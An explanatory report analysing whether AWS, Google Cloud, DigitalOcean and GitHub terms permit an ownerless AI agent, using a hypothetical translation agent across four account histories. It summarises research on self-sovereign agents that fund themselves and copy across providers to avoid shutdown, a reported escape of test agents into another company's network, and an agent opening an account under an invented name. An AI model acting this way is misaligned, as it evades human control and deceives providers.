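# Whether cloud providers' rules forbid a well-behaved AI agent that nobody owns

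## What is an ownerless agent, and which rules apply to it?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works in a loop, planning a step, carrying it out with software tools, and using the result to plan the next one. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses that loop to distinguish an agent from a model that answers a single prompt. Many agents run on computers rented from a cloud or hosting company. Under this arrangement, called infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the company supplies computing, storage or networking, and the customer decides what software to put on it.

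Normally a person or firm opens the cloud account, pays the bill and is held responsible if something goes wrong. But software can now hold money and buy services, so an agent can keep running after its owner has died or closed down. An agent might even open an account that never had a person or firm behind it. Do mainstream providers' rules forbid such an agent if it pays on time and harms no one? This question is narrower than whether such agents are dangerous or whether anyone should build them, and the answer depends a good deal on the rule.

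### What "ownerless" leaves out

In this report, an ownerless agent is an AI agent that keeps running although no living person or existing organisation directs it or is accountable for it. A well-behaved agent pays its bills, breaks no conduct rules and gives nobody reason to complain.

Whether an agent has an owner is a separate question from whether it behaves well. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose*, a 2026 newsletter essay, discusses OpenAI agents that got out of a test environment and into the network of another AI company, Hugging Face. Nobody had approved this, but the badly behaved agents still had an owner, since they were running on OpenAI's own machines, where staff could have cut the power. The essay also allows for agents that no human controls but that do lawful, useful work.

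Most agents act for a principal, meaning the person or organisation they represent and whom their acts bind. Someone who tells an assistant to book a trip and then goes to bed has delegated a lot, but she still has to pay for the trip, so broad delegation doesn't make an agent ownerless. An agent with no principal can still have an owner. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) separates an agent's mandate (its authority to act for a principal) from its ownership (who keeps it running and can stop it). For example, a company could release an agent that serves no client and takes no instructions, but that the company's engineers can still shut down. According to the paper, the owner is responsible for such an agent.

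An agent with an inattentive owner is harder to tell apart from an ownerless one. Suppose a man set up an agent two years ago, forgot about it, and never looks at his card statement. Nobody is really directing that agent, but he is still responsible for it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, holds its customer responsible for nearly everything that happens under the account, whether or not the customer authorised it. From outside, though, a forgetful owner looks the same as a dead one. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a piece of speculative design about agents on blockchains, observe that no rule of the chain distinguishes a dead owner's wallet from a sleeping owner's. A hosting company that collects its fees automatically is in much the same position until it needs a reply from the owner. Hu and Fangting also count an agent as "principal-less" when its owner has merely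 lost the keys. Under the definition above, that agent still has an owner, because a provider or a court could hold a living person to account.

A hidden owner is also different from no owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) groups ownerless systems with systems whose owner nobody can identify. That grouping makes sense for someone who has been harmed and wants a person to sue, but not for reading a contract, because a hidden owner can still be a party to it.

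Agents can lose their owners in fairly ordinary ways. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, imagines an automated newsletter that gathers articles, mails them out and collects payment. If the record of who owns it goes missing, the software keeps running. Fagan says software can become untraceable through carelessness, deliberate design or emergent behaviour, such as agents starting other agents that nobody asked for. He also argues that such software could gain a new owner under property law. If the code sits on a big provider's servers, he would generally give it to the first party to gain decrypted access and take custody. An agent whose owner has died would also stop being ownerless once an executor took over that person's affairs. Being ownerless can therefore be temporary, and it is more about whether anyone is actually there to direct the agent and answer for it than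 about legal title.

### Agents that pay their own way

The fullest account of how software could get by without a sponsor comes from Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*. They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that keeps itself running by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans, decides and acts through digital interfaces without ongoing human participation. The definition unpacks into four properties:

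- Operational independence: the agent does its work without real-time human oversight.
- Resource autonomy: it gets, manages and spends enough money or computing credit to keep going without a fixed human sponsor.
- Persistence: it can move or copy itself between infrastructures, so that no single party can easily shut it down.
- Adaptive capability: it can change its behaviour, strategies or tools as conditions change.

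None of the four properties concerns ownership. Qu and colleagues describe an arrangement in which each copy of an agent keeps a private wallet and passes part of its surplus to the developer, as a kind of tax. They expect arrangements that pay the developer to appear earlier than fully independent ones. An agent can therefore be nominally self-sovereign while the developer takes part of its profits. An ownerless agent, in turn, may have only some of the four properties.

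One proposed scale divides the path to self-sovereignty into four levels. At level 1 an agent can use tools over many steps, but a human sponsor supplies its accounts and computing and can stop it by ending the process or revoking its credentials. At level 2 the agent controls its own funds and earns enough to cover its costs. At level 3 it can also rent new machines and copy itself onto them, and its line of copies survives if it starts new ones faster than others shut them down. At level 4 it can also revise its own strategies and code, test the changes and install them.

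The threshold for level 2 is a break-even condition. Over some chosen period, such as a day or a week, expected revenue must at least equal operating cost:

E[R] ≥ C_op = C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

Here C_inf is the cost of running the language model, C_tool the cost of outside tools and services, C_cloud the rent for computing and storage, C_tx the payment fees, and C_retry the money wasted on failed attempts. In an example from Qu and colleagues' March 2026 version, an agent earns $5 for work such as a poster design and pays $0.75 in running costs.

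An imagined agent that translates documents for a fee can show the terms separately. It runs on a single rented server, charges $1.50 a document and gets five orders a day. One customer in five never pays. One translation in five comes out badly, so the agent has to run the model on it again. All the prices are invented.

| Item | Working | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expected revenue, E[R] | 5 orders × 80% paid × $1.50 | $6.00 |
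| Model, C_inf | 5 × $0.40 | $2.00 |
| Tool for reading scanned pages, C_tool | 5 × $0.06 | $0.30 |
| Server rent, C_cloud | fixed | $0.80 |
| Payment fees, C_tx | 4 payments × $0.05 | $0.20 |
| Repeated work, C_retry | 1 × $0.40 | $0.40 |
| Operating cost, C_op | sum of the five costs | $3.70 |

The condition holds, with $2.30 a day to spare. If business drops to one order a day, expected revenue falls to $1.20 and cost to $1.38, because the rent stays the same, and the agent loses 18 cents a day. With $40 saved, it could keep paying every bill in full for about seven months. So an agent can fail the break-even test for months and still be well-behaved towards its host. When it defaults, the provider can act on the unpaid bill without asking who owns the software.

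The March version of the paper interprets the benchmarks of the time as showing that agents can cover their costs on a range of tasks. The April version is more pessimistic. It emphasises the Remote Labor Index, a test built from freelance projects, where even strong agents completed only 2.5% of the work to standard. But that figure comes from 2025 agents, and the projects included work such as 3D modelling and architectural design. Qu and colleagues make the more relevant point that an agent only has to make money in some narrow line of work, and translation looks like a fair candidate.

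Money doesn't get the translator past what Qu and colleagues call the choke point of level 2. To run, it still depends on one host, or on one identity-gated account, meaning an account that a provider opens only after some check on who is asking. Anyone with the key can use a cryptocurrency wallet without proving who they are, but the provider physically controls the server and can switch it off. The translator would then stop, whatever its balance, so whether it keeps running depends more on the provider's view of its account than on its profit.

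In the paper's scheme, an agent gets past the choke point by copying itself elsewhere. Qu and colleagues conclude that control by cloud companies and governments would make such agents rarer without ruling them out. They may be right that some would survive, but the rules would still apply at mainstream providers, where every new machine needs an account. An agent with twenty accounts would have to satisfy the terms of each one.

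### One translator, four accounts

The translator makes a useful test case because it is so dull. It stays on its one server, makes no copies, does honest work and pays the rent from its earnings. Keep all of that fixed and vary only the history of the account. The account holder is the person or organisation that the provider's contract treats as its customer, and there are four cases:

- Case A: the account belongs to a person who has died, and no heir or executor has stepped in.
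- Case B: the account belongs to a company that has gone through dissolution and no longer exists.
- Case C: the agent opened the account itself, under an invented name.
- Case D: the agent opened the account itself and stated truthfully that it has no owner.

Reid and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent may lack an accountable principal. It may happen by circumstance, because the agent has outlived or become separated from its human, or by design, because someone set it up to act on its own behalf. A and B are cases of circumstance, while C and D fit the idea of design, at least if whoever released the agent meant it to operate on its own. The legal question in A and B is what became of the contract a real customer once agreed to, and in C and D it is whether a contract ever existed.

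The four cases also look different in the provider's records. *Registration of Owner-Less Agents as Economic Principals* (Morrison, 2026) proposes a machine-run test that classes an agent as owner-less if its credential has an empty field where the party it acts for would be named. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper with no authority as a standard. Morrison wrote it because other drafts on agent identity either require a person or organisation at the root or leave the ownerless case undefined. Applied to the translator, the test would pick out case D, whose record is truthful, and probably no other. The records in A and B show a name that used to be valid, and the records in C show a name that never was.

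The agent in Case C translates honestly and pays its rent, but it has given the provider a false name. It counts as well-behaved here only in the sense that it does nothing objectionable with the server. The false name may itself breach the provider's terms, however the agent uses the server.

### Where the rules are

Providers spread their rules over several documents with different purposes. AWS is a convenient example because its legal page has a line on each.

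The acceptable-use policy (AUP) lists what customers may not use the services for. It covers conduct, meaning what comes out of the server and what it does to other people. Most readers would check it first to see whether a provider forbids something, and reading the lists is enough to tell whether any AUP mentions software without an owner.

The customer agreement is the main contract. It sets out who may be a customer, what duties they have, including payment, and how the contract ends. AWS addresses its June 2026 version to "you or the entity you represent" and requires customers to declare that they can lawfully make contracts. Some clauses directly affect the translator. AWS may suspend a customer that is in dissolution (case B), and nobody may transfer the contract without AWS's consent, which could matter to an heir in case A.

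The service terms then add conditions for particular products. AWS's service terms begin with a section that applies to all services, so even a customer who rents only a plain server is bound by that section.

Under the AWS customer agreement, the service terms prevail over the agreement itself, which prevails over the policies, including the AUP. The agreement also incorporates the policies by reference, so violating the AUP breaches the agreement. But an agent can comply with the whole AUP, which doesn't mention owners, and still fail to meet the customer agreement's requirements.

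Public law is separate from the providers' rules, because providers didn't write it and can't waive it. Contract law decides whether a click by software binds anybody. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule, where it is a legal duty and not just a provider's own practice, requires a company to establish who its customer is. A provider might be content with case D, but a statute could still prevent it.

In all four layers, it matters whether a rule forbids something that software does or requires somebody to answer for it. One can tell by imagining a living, consenting adult behind the translator's account, with the software unchanged. If the breach would remain, the rule is about conduct; otherwise, it is about having someone to answer for the software. Spamming would still break a ban on spam, but the account would now meet a requirement that the customer be able to make contracts.

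Proposals for future rules differ widely in how they would treat ownerless agents. Under the legal architecture in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), an agent set up to act on its own behalf could not register at all, and one that had become separated from its principal would lose its authority once its credential expired or it went too long without checking in. The quality of its translations would make no difference. The Hyperdimensional essay proposes giving agents with no human behind them their own identifiers, blacklisting those that commit crimes, and admitting the lawful ones to the ordinary economy. Leibo and colleagues suggest borrowing from maritime law, under which a court can arrest and sell a ship whose owner never appears. Claims would then be brought against the agent itself and its funds.

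Existing contracts are less clear-cut than any of these proposals. Many of their clauses are written as though a customer will be there to read a notice, fix a breach or close the account, but they neither forbid an ownerless agent nor require an owner. Such a clause is much less clearly a prohibition than a ban on spam is. This uncertainty matters most in cases A and B, where the provider once had a customer and may have no sign that it has lost one.

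## Do acceptable-use policies forbid software with no owner?

The acceptable-use policies at AWS and Google Cloud don't forbid software with no owner. Neither company's list of forbidden uses includes anything about software ownership. A few clauses could still cause problems for some of the four translators, mainly the one that signed up under an invented name. Other hosts have their own policies and may forbid ownerless software.

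### The two lists

The policy that AWS (2021) applies to its customers dates from 1 July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, and was still on the company's website in August 2026. It forbids customers to use the services for illegal or fraudulent activity, to violate other people's rights, to threaten or encourage violence or other serious harm, to promote child sexual abuse, to violate the security of computers and networks, or to send spam. Customers also may not help or allow others to do these things. All six prohibitions restrict how the services are used, and none specifies what kind of person or thing the user has to be.

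Google Cloud has nine general prohibitions, plus extra ones for Google Maps and for Workspace, its email and office software. The general ones overlap heavily with AWS's. Google also bans tampering with its services, probing them for weaknesses, and using them to access another Google product in a way that breaks that product's terms.

By these standards the translator is an easy customer.

| Kind of prohibition | AWS, dated 1 July 2021 | Google Cloud, as of 15 October 2026 | The translator |
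|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the law | Illegal activity | Illegal activity; any unlawful purpose | Translation is lawful, but see below on tax and registration |
| Fraud | Fraudulent activity | Any fraudulent purpose, such as phishing or a pyramid scheme | Open to argument if it gave an invented name (case C) |
| Other people's rights | Violating the rights of others | Violating legal rights; invasive, infringing or defamatory purposes | Complies, unless a client sends something she has no right to copy |
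| Violence and abuse | Encouraging violence, terrorism or serious harm; promoting child sexual abuse | Engaging in, promoting or encouraging terrorism, serious violence or child abuse | Complies |
| Attacks on systems | Violating the security, integrity or availability of any user, network or computer | Malware; unauthorised access; disruption; circumventing or probing the services | Complies |
| Spam | Unsolicited mass messages | Unsolicited mass messages | Complies, since it writes only to people who placed an order |
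| Misuse of other products | No such item | Reaching another Google product in breach of its terms | Complies, since it uses none |

The entry on other people's rights is about conduct. Someone might send the translator a novel that is still in copyright, and translating it could infringe the author's rights. Both policies would then apply, just as they would to a translation bureau with a living owner, and putting a consenting adult behind the account wouldn't cure the breach.

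The ban on illegal activity is a harder case because what counts as illegal depends on other laws, including those that require someone to be responsible for a business. The translator takes in money every day. In many countries, a person with that income would have to declare it for tax and might have to register as a trader. Nobody is doing either for the translator. If a court treated the whole business as unlawful for that reason, the agent would be violating a conduct rule because it has no owner.

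This is a serious argument, but it has two weaknesses. First, tax and registration laws put duties on persons, so where there is no person, it isn't obvious that anyone has broken them. (In case A, the earnings arguably belong to the dead man's estate, so an executor, if one eventually appeared, might have to pay tax on them.) Second, the policies prohibit using the services *for* something illegal, and few people would call a plumber's work illegal because he broke the law by never filing a tax return.

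Google also bans gaining "unauthorized access" to its services. An agent's authority ordinarily ends when the person he acts for dies, so one could argue that the translator has been using the dead man's account without authority since his death. But that argument treats the translator as an agent in the legal sense, and the law has generally treated software as a tool. The translator also gained its access while the man was alive and willing. Google lists this ban in the same item as disrupting and impairing the services, which suggests that it had intruders in mind, such as a stranger who guessed the dead man's password.

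Both policies address a "You", which Google defines as the customer, reseller or other authorised user. It would be odd to read this as meaning that an account with no "You" behind it can't comply, since a customer complies with a list of forbidden uses by not doing the things on it. Whether there is a "You", and who can be one, is a matter for the customer agreement.

### Google's sentence about AI agents

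Google's policy does mention agents. It says that if a customer is using "Agentic AI Services or AI Agents", "this AUP applies to such use." The date and the definitions are worth checking, because a quick reader might take this sentence for a special set of rules for autonomous software.

The sentence is new. It does not appear in the October policy of Google Cloud (2025), the February revision of Google Cloud (2026), or the version of 23 June 2026, when Google Cloud merged its separate Maps policy into the main one. It was there by 15 October. In late August, Google Cloud's public summary of changes to its terms listed nothing after the June revision for this policy, so the company probably added the sentence in September or the first half of October, although a summary can leave out a small edit. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), part of a log of contract changes with machine-written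 summaries, shows that on 13 October the site detected that Google Cloud had extended the use restrictions in its main terms to "AI Agents". Google may well have revised both documents together.

How much the absence of a ban means depends on when the policy was written. AWS wrote its list in 2021, and may have left out ownerless software only because nobody had thought of it. Google considered agents specifically in 2026, and it applied its existing prohibitions to them without requiring each agent to have a responsible person. That isn't permission, but it is better evidence than AWS's list that ownerless agents are allowed. Either company could still add a ban. AWS can revise its policy by posting a new version, and it treats continued use of its services as agreement, so a ban on ownerless software could put the translator in breach immediately.

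The policy uses the definition of "AI Agents" in Google's Service Specific Terms, which set conditions for particular products. The July 2026 version defined them as goal-oriented AI systems or workflows that perform tasks "on behalf of Customer", whether supervised or autonomous, and that the customer may create, orchestrate or initiate within an "Agentic AI Service". That term covers Gemini Enterprise, Google's product for building and running agents at work, and other agent features of its cloud platform.

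A translator running its own code on a plain rented server isn't an "AI Agent" under this definition, however autonomous it is, because nobody built or started it inside Google's agent products. The policy's nine general prohibitions still apply to it, with or without the new sentence, because the policy covers all use of Google's services, including rented servers.

Suppose instead that the man in case A had built the translator in Gemini Enterprise and then died. The translator would have fitted the definition while he was alive, but after his death one could doubt whether it was still doing anything on behalf of a customer. The best argument against the ownerless agent is that Google's definition of an agent requires a customer, so Google has only ever agreed to host agents that have one. But a definition doesn't forbid what falls outside it. If the translator stopped being an "AI Agent"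 when the man died, the sentence about AI Agents would stop applying to it, and the ordinary rules would still apply.

Google's Service Specific Terms have a clause that could more plausibly be read as a prohibition. It makes the customer "solely responsible" for what an agent does and for giving it access to data and systems. The customer is also responsible for exercising judgment and supervision when an agent is in production use, to avoid potential harm. Nobody is supervising the dead man's translator, so if the clause creates a duty to supervise, that duty has not been met since he died.

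The clause more likely settles who bears the loss if an agent does damage. "Solely responsible" is common contract language for that purpose, and a strict duty of supervision would fit poorly with a definition that allows agents to work autonomously. If the clause did impose that duty, an owner who forgot about an agent would also be in breach, so the rule would be against neglect, with having no owner as the extreme case. Either way, the clause covers only Google's agent products, so it doesn't apply to the translator on a plain server.

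Google's new sentence links to examples and "guidelines and recommendations" for using agents safely. These can show how Google interprets its prohibitions, but it would be odd to introduce a new prohibition there.

The choice of language model could matter more to the translator than anything Google has written about agents. If it uses one of Google's generative models, Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) becomes part of the acceptable-use policy for that service. The first group of restrictions in that policy covers dangerous and illegal activities, such as facilitating violent extremism. The Service Specific Terms also bar customers from building generative AI into a website that people under 18 are likely to use, and from using Google's AI services to develop a competing product. A public translation site might well attract schoolchildren, and Google sells translation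 itself, so even an honest translator could be breaking both of these rules. A human owner running the same site would be breaking them as well.

### A rule that does require human beings

One Google rule comes close to requiring a human user. Since October 2025, Google has barred organisations that use Workspace from sharing files through user accounts that represent a department or task rather than a particular person. For example, a firm's accounts department may not pass documents around through a shared user called Invoices.

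The rule doesn't cover rented servers, because it applies only to Workspace, the education version of Workspace, and Cloud Identity, a service for managing staff log-ins. It also covers only end-user accounts, which are the log-ins a customer gives out within its own organisation, and not the account the customer uses to rent things from Google. The translator has no staff to give log-ins to. Even a company that managed its server administrators through Cloud Identity would break the rule only if it created a non-human user to share files.

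The Workspace rule still shows that Google can write a requirement for a human being when it wants one, and Google's general list contains nothing similar. Lawyers often argue that a drafter who includes a requirement in one place and omits it in another did so on purpose. That argument has only limited force here, because the Workspace rule sits beside bans on sharing one person's account and on reselling accounts. Google was probably protecting its revenue from user accounts rather than making a decision about accountability.

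### Does an invented name make harmless use fraudulent?

Both policies prohibit fraudulent use, and the agent in case C got its account by giving the provider a false name. Whether this broke the policy depends on what counts as fraud and on whether the ban covers how an account is obtained or only how it is used.

In a civil claim for fraud, common-law courts usually require that someone knowingly made a false statement about something important to get another party to rely on it. The other party must then have relied on it and lost something as a result. The invented name meets most of these conditions, at least if whoever released the agent intended it to lie. If the agent made up the name unprompted, it's unclear whose knowledge would count. The provider relied on the name when it opened the account, but a loss is harder to show because the provider has received its full rent every month.

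A provider can reasonably reply that it agreed to deal with a customer it could find if something went wrong, and that a customer it can't find is a real risk it never accepted. Some laws don't require an actual loss. Under England's Fraud Act 2006, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation with the intention of making a gain. Someone who sends an agent out to earn money under a false name could come close to committing fraud.

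The opposing argument is that giving a false name at sign-up does not break Google's rule, which prohibits using its services for a fraudulent *purpose*. Google's examples include phishing and pyramid schemes, in which the customer uses the server to cheat people, whereas the translator uses its server to translate. An applicant gives a false name to obtain the service, before using it for anything. Providers that want accurate account details would naturally require them in the customer agreement.

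AWS's wording is broader. Its policy covers the company's website as well as its services, and prohibits using either for fraudulent activity. An applicant who signs up online is using the website, so AWS would need to show only that the sign-up was fraudulent, not the translations. Google's policy covers use of "the Services" and doesn't mention its website. Google could instead invoke its ban on circumventing "any aspect of the Services", arguing that a false name gets round the checks at sign-up. That argument works only if those checks are part of the services and not a condition for obtaining them.

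So AWS has the better textual case against the agent with the invented name, but it's uncertain because it depends on whether a false name is fraud when the customer always meant to pay and always has paid. A provider that suspects fraud can investigate before a court answers that question.

Under either company's policy, the problem is the lie, so a person who opened an account under an invented name and ran the same translator would face the same argument. The agent that truthfully reported having no owner (case D) would not. Taking a real person's name or bank card would be considerably worse than inventing a name, since it would also violate that person's rights.

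The accounts of the dead man and the dissolved company are different because the names on them were accurate when the customers gave them, and an out-of-date record isn't a false statement. But if the provider asked whether the dead man still ran the account, and the agent replied in his name that he did, the agent would then be in much the same position as the one that invented its customer.

### AWS's clauses on cooperation and compliance

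After its six prohibitions, the AWS policy has two sentences that seem to assume a customer who is there to act. The customer agrees to help AWS remedy any violation. When deciding whether there has been a violation, AWS may consider the customer's "ability and willingness to comply", including any policies and processes for preventing, finding and removing prohibited content.

A lawyer for AWS could plausibly argue that an account with nobody behind it has fallen short of the policy since its owner disappeared, even if the server has never done anything wrong. A dead owner is neither able nor willing to comply, and a dissolved company can't keep a promise to cooperate. AWS's policy also treats ability to comply as relevant separately from how the customer has actually behaved.

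Both sentences depend on some other violation. The duty to cooperate is a duty to remedy violations, so it doesn't apply to an account that has none. AWS may weigh ability and willingness in deciding whether a customer has done one of the six things the policy prohibits, but lacking them isn't itself a violation. The reference to removing prohibited content suggests that AWS was thinking of customers who host other people's material. A discussion forum with working moderation, for example, shouldn't be in violation because one user posted something vile overnight. It would be perverse to use that allowance against a customer that has never hosted anything prohibited.

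The narrower interpretation fits the text much better, but the owner's absence still matters. Suppose the publisher of the copyrighted novel complains to AWS. If the translator has a living owner, she might reply that afternoon, delete the file and start screening long uploads. AWS could reasonably conclude that one file slipped through and that she hasn't violated the policy.

With no owner, the result depends on where the complaint goes. If it goes to an email account the agent reads, the agent might delete the file and block similar ones within minutes. AWS would then have the practical result it wanted, and the agent's filter is arguably a process for removing prohibited content. But AWS probably didn't consider in 2021 whether an agent's actions can show *the customer's* willingness to comply when the customer is dead. If the complaint goes to the dead customer's private inbox, nobody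 deletes the file, and AWS would have good grounds to treat as a violation something it might have forgiven if the customer had answered.

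## Who do customer agreements allow to hold an account?

Customer agreements restrict ownerless agents more than acceptable-use policies do. AWS and Google Cloud write theirs for a customer who is a person or an organisation, and AWS expects that customer to be legally able to make contracts. Neither company requires a human to open the account, but GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, does.

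Whether the translator may hold its account depends largely on who opened it. If the agent signed up by itself (cases C and D), it probably failed to meet AWS's terms when it accepted them. The dead man and the dissolved company (cases A and B) met the terms when they signed up, and few clauses require an account holder to still exist.

### What AWS expects of a customer

AWS makes its customer agreement with "you or the entity you represent," and the agreement starts when someone clicks "I Accept" or first uses a service, whichever comes first. The customer represents that it can lawfully make contracts, and AWS gives a minor as an example of someone who can't. A representation is a statement of fact that one side makes to get the other to agree. If it is false, the other side can often get out of the deal. Anyone who signs up on behalf of a company also represents that they have authority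 to bind it.

A piece of software probably can't be the "you" in AWS's agreement. AWS defines an end user as "any individual or entity", and its own example of an entity is the company someone works for. Lawyers normally use "individual" for a human being and "entity" for a company, partnership or similar organization. AWS doesn't define "entity", so it could be argued that an AI agent is one, but it would take a new law or a very unusual court ruling for a translation program to count.

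The agent in case D has been honest with AWS about having no owner, but it may still have made a false statement about its capacity. Suppose it typed "autonomous software, no owner" into the box for a company name. It still had to click "I Accept", and so represent that it could lawfully make contracts. The note doesn't change that, because under the agreement, different terms that a customer writes into an online registration don't bind AWS. If software can't make contracts, the representation is false. Accusing the agent of a breach would be a little circular, though, because a party that can't make contracts has no contract to break. AWS would do better to argue that the agent never became its customer.

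AWS also requires a valid email address and a valid form of payment, neither of which has to belong to a human. In case A, payment is the requirement most likely to cause trouble, because banks normally freeze a customer's accounts when they learn that he has died. If the dead man's card stops working and nothing replaces it, the account no longer has a valid form of payment, however much the translator has earned. DigitalOcean's *Terms of Service Agreement*, dated July 2026, provides for payment in stablecoin (a cryptocurrency tied to the value of ordinary money) where the company offers that option. An agent with its own wallet could in principle keep paying there after the bank had frozen the man's account.

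One AWS clause does mention owners. Customers warrant that they, their financial institutions, and "any party that owns or controls" either of them are not on a sanctions list. This can't be a requirement to have an owner, since nobody owns an ordinary human customer. If nobody owns or controls the translator, then nobody on a sanctions list does, so that part of the warranty is true. The invented name in case C causes a different problem, because AWS would be checking sanctions lists for a man who doesn't exist.

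### Responsible for everything, supervising nothing

AWS holds customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, except activity caused by AWS's own breach of the agreement. Google Cloud's October 2025 terms make the customer responsible for "any use of its Account", and DigitalOcean has a similar clause.

These clauses don't seem to require a living customer, even though a dead man can't be responsible for anything. They settle who pays when something goes wrong, and they don't oblige the customer to know what is going on. AWS's clause expressly covers activity that the customer never authorised, so AWS must expect that customers sometimes won't know. A man who hasn't looked at his server for two years doesn't breach the clause by not looking, and it's hard to see how he would start to breach it by dying. His death does change how much the clause is worth to AWS, which might have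 to claim against his estate in case A and might find nobody to claim against in case B.

Google has taken the same approach to agents, making the customer financially responsible. According to ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms*, Google's October 2026 revision extended the customer's indemnity (a promise to cover Google's losses) to breaches that involve AI Agents. The summary mentions no change to the rules on who may hold an account, and Google Cloud listed none in its own record of changes up to August.

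Google also requires a "monitored communications channel" only from customers who mainly use its cloud to host other people's content or to run a marketplace. The translator does neither, so the requirement doesn't apply to it.

DigitalOcean goes further by requiring customers who use its AI features to ensure that "appropriate qualified personnel" review the output, and it describes the features as intended to operate with human oversight. If the translator got its translations from a language model supplied by DigitalOcean, this requirement could well apply, and nobody has reviewed a translation since the owner died. The requirement wouldn't apply if the translator only rented a server from DigitalOcean and used another company's model.

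A living owner who neglected their agent would also break this clause, as they would Google's clause on supervising agents. An ownerless agent might comply by paying a freelance proofreader from its earnings, unless "personnel" means people whom the customer employs. DigitalOcean presumably didn't intend that arrangement, but the freelancer would do the review it requires.

### Can someone take over the account?

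If an AWS customer tries to transfer the agreement without AWS's prior written consent, the transfer is void. A customer therefore can't make an agent an account holder with no owner just by signing the contract over to it. If the man in case A knew he was dying and tried this so that the translator could carry on as its own account holder, the account would stay in his name. After his death, it would be an ordinary example of case A.

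Death itself doesn't breach the clause, because the clause restricts what customers do with the agreement, and a man who dies hasn't assigned it to anyone. AWS also forbids customers to sell or transfer their log-in details to "any other entity or person", but lets them disclose a private key (a code that a program uses to identify itself) to agents and subcontractors who work for them. The man gave the translator its key while he was alive. The ban on transfers didn't cover this if software isn't an entity or a person, and if it is one, the exception for agents probably allowed it.

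The clause matters more when a person wants to take over the account. But in the Service Terms, which prevail over the main agreement, AWS consents in advance to the assignment of an account "from one entity to another", provided that the parties meet its published requirements. A buyer of the company's business in case B could have used this before the company dissolved. It's less clear that the dead man's niece could use it, since AWS elsewhere distinguishes entities from individuals, and she might have to ask for consent separately.

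DigitalOcean's terms are less consistent. They forbid users to transfer the rights they receive, but they also provide that some older accounts lose a free-bandwidth perk if their owners transfer them to a third party, which suggests that accounts do sometimes change hands.

### A customer that has gone out of business

AWS comes closest to a rule about vanished customers in its list of reasons for suspending an account. It may suspend a customer that has "ceased to operate in the ordinary course", has handed over its assets for the benefit of creditors, or has become the subject of a bankruptcy, liquidation, dissolution or similar proceeding. AWS must give notice, but the suspension can start at once.

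The dissolved company in case B fits this description well. AWS's power would have started before the translator lost its owner, since companies often stop trading months before they leave the register. The company was the customer, so the customer has ceased to operate even though the translator still takes orders every day and pays its rent. AWS can also rely on the dissolution alone. In some countries the registrar can strike a company off just for failing to file its accounts. Whether that is a "proceeding" is arguable, but a company that no longer exists isn't operating in the ordinary course.

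The clause fits the dead man much less well, because "ceased to operate" is an odd way to describe a death and everything else on the list is about a failing or closing business. AWS could say that his business stopped operating normally when he died if he sold the translations as a sole trader, but that argument is weak if he ran the translator as a hobby.

AWS can suspend an account on this ground even if the customer did nothing wrong. Material breach of the agreement is a separate reason for suspension, and a company doesn't break any promise in the agreement by dissolving. Suspension is also optional, so AWS can leave the server running. If it does suspend the account and the problem can't be remedied, it may terminate the agreement. Dissolution can sometimes be remedied, because some countries let former directors restore a company to the register.

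Google Cloud, by contrast, removed its right to terminate the agreement for insolvency in October 2025. It gave no reason in its record of changes, though American bankruptcy law often prevents companies from enforcing such clauses anyway. Insolvency differs from dissolution, since an insolvent company still exists and a solvent one can dissolve. Still, the two companies now differ in how closely they tie an account to the health of the business that holds it.

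### Accurate at sign-up, or accurate for good?

Of the four agents, the one in case C most clearly breaks the customer agreements. AWS's Service Terms require customers to ensure that the information they provide through its website is "accurate, complete, and not misleading", and give registration details as an example. DigitalOcean's *Service Terms*, dated October 2026, has almost the same sentence. An invented name breaks this rule, and AWS doesn't have to show that anyone was dishonest or lost money, as it would under the ban on fraud.

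Google's wording is softer and says customers are "responsible for" the information they give when they create an account. A customer who gives a false name therefore bears the consequences, but Google would find it harder to show that he broke a promise to tell the truth.

In cases A and B the details were accurate when the customer gave them, so it matters whether the duty of accuracy continues afterward. AWS's duty covers information that the customer provides, and the dead man has provided none since he died. AWS also makes customers responsible for keeping their email address current, but a mailbox that still receives messages arguably meets that standard, even if nobody opens them.

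Other hosts expect customers to keep their details accurate. DigitalOcean requires current account and billing information, updated promptly when something changes. OVHcloud, a French company, asked in its 2024 terms for details such as a name, address and bank details, and had clients promise to keep them correct for the whole contract. The *Terms and Conditions* of Informaten, a small German host, impose a similar duty that also covers identity data.

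A dead man's cloud account still has his correct name, but the other details go out of date one by one, as the bank closes his account and the landlord finds a new tenant. At some point OVHcloud or DigitalOcean could fairly say that nobody had kept the record up to date. But the customer who owed them that duty is dead, so his estate is responsible for the failure, if anyone is. The company in case B may have breached the same duty while it still had staff who could have logged in and changed the address.

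Domain names have the tightest deadline. If the man registered the domain name for the translator's site through AWS, the *Amazon Route 53 Domain Name Registration Agreement* required him to correct his contact information within seven days of any change. An account can therefore comply with the terms for the server but breach those for the domain name.

The AWS agreement has no general requirement that customers produce an identity document. DigitalOcean relies heavily on payment information. Its help page *Why do I need to enter a payment method?* says the company uses this information to verify customers' identity and keep out "spammers and bots". The company probably means bots that abuse the service, since plenty of harmless software runs on its machines. A working card shows that a bank once accepted somebody as a customer, but it doesn't show that the person is still alive.

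Informaten looks more closely at who the customer is. It may ask for suitable evidence and withhold service while it clarifies the position. If it turns out that the customer lacked sufficient legal capacity to make the contract, Informaten may refuse further service and reverse the transaction. The clause was written with children in mind, and under it incapacity is a reason to undo the contract, not an offence.

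### GitHub's human-only rule

GitHub's terms of April 2026 include an explicit rule: "You must be a human to create an Account." They also don't permit accounts registered by bots or other automated methods. The agents in cases C and D would both break these terms by signing up, even if they were honest about what they are.

GitHub allows "machine accounts", which exist only to perform automated tasks, provided that an individual human sets up the account, accepts the terms on its behalf, provides a valid email address and is responsible for its actions. Several people may direct the machine, but the account's owner is ultimately responsible. Each person may have one free machine account in addition to a free personal one.

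The rule predates the current worry about AI agents. In November 2020, when the typical machine was a script that tested new code, GitHub's corporate terms already defined a machine account in nearly the same way. GitHub evidently wanted somebody to be responsible for the script, and the definition also fits an AI agent.

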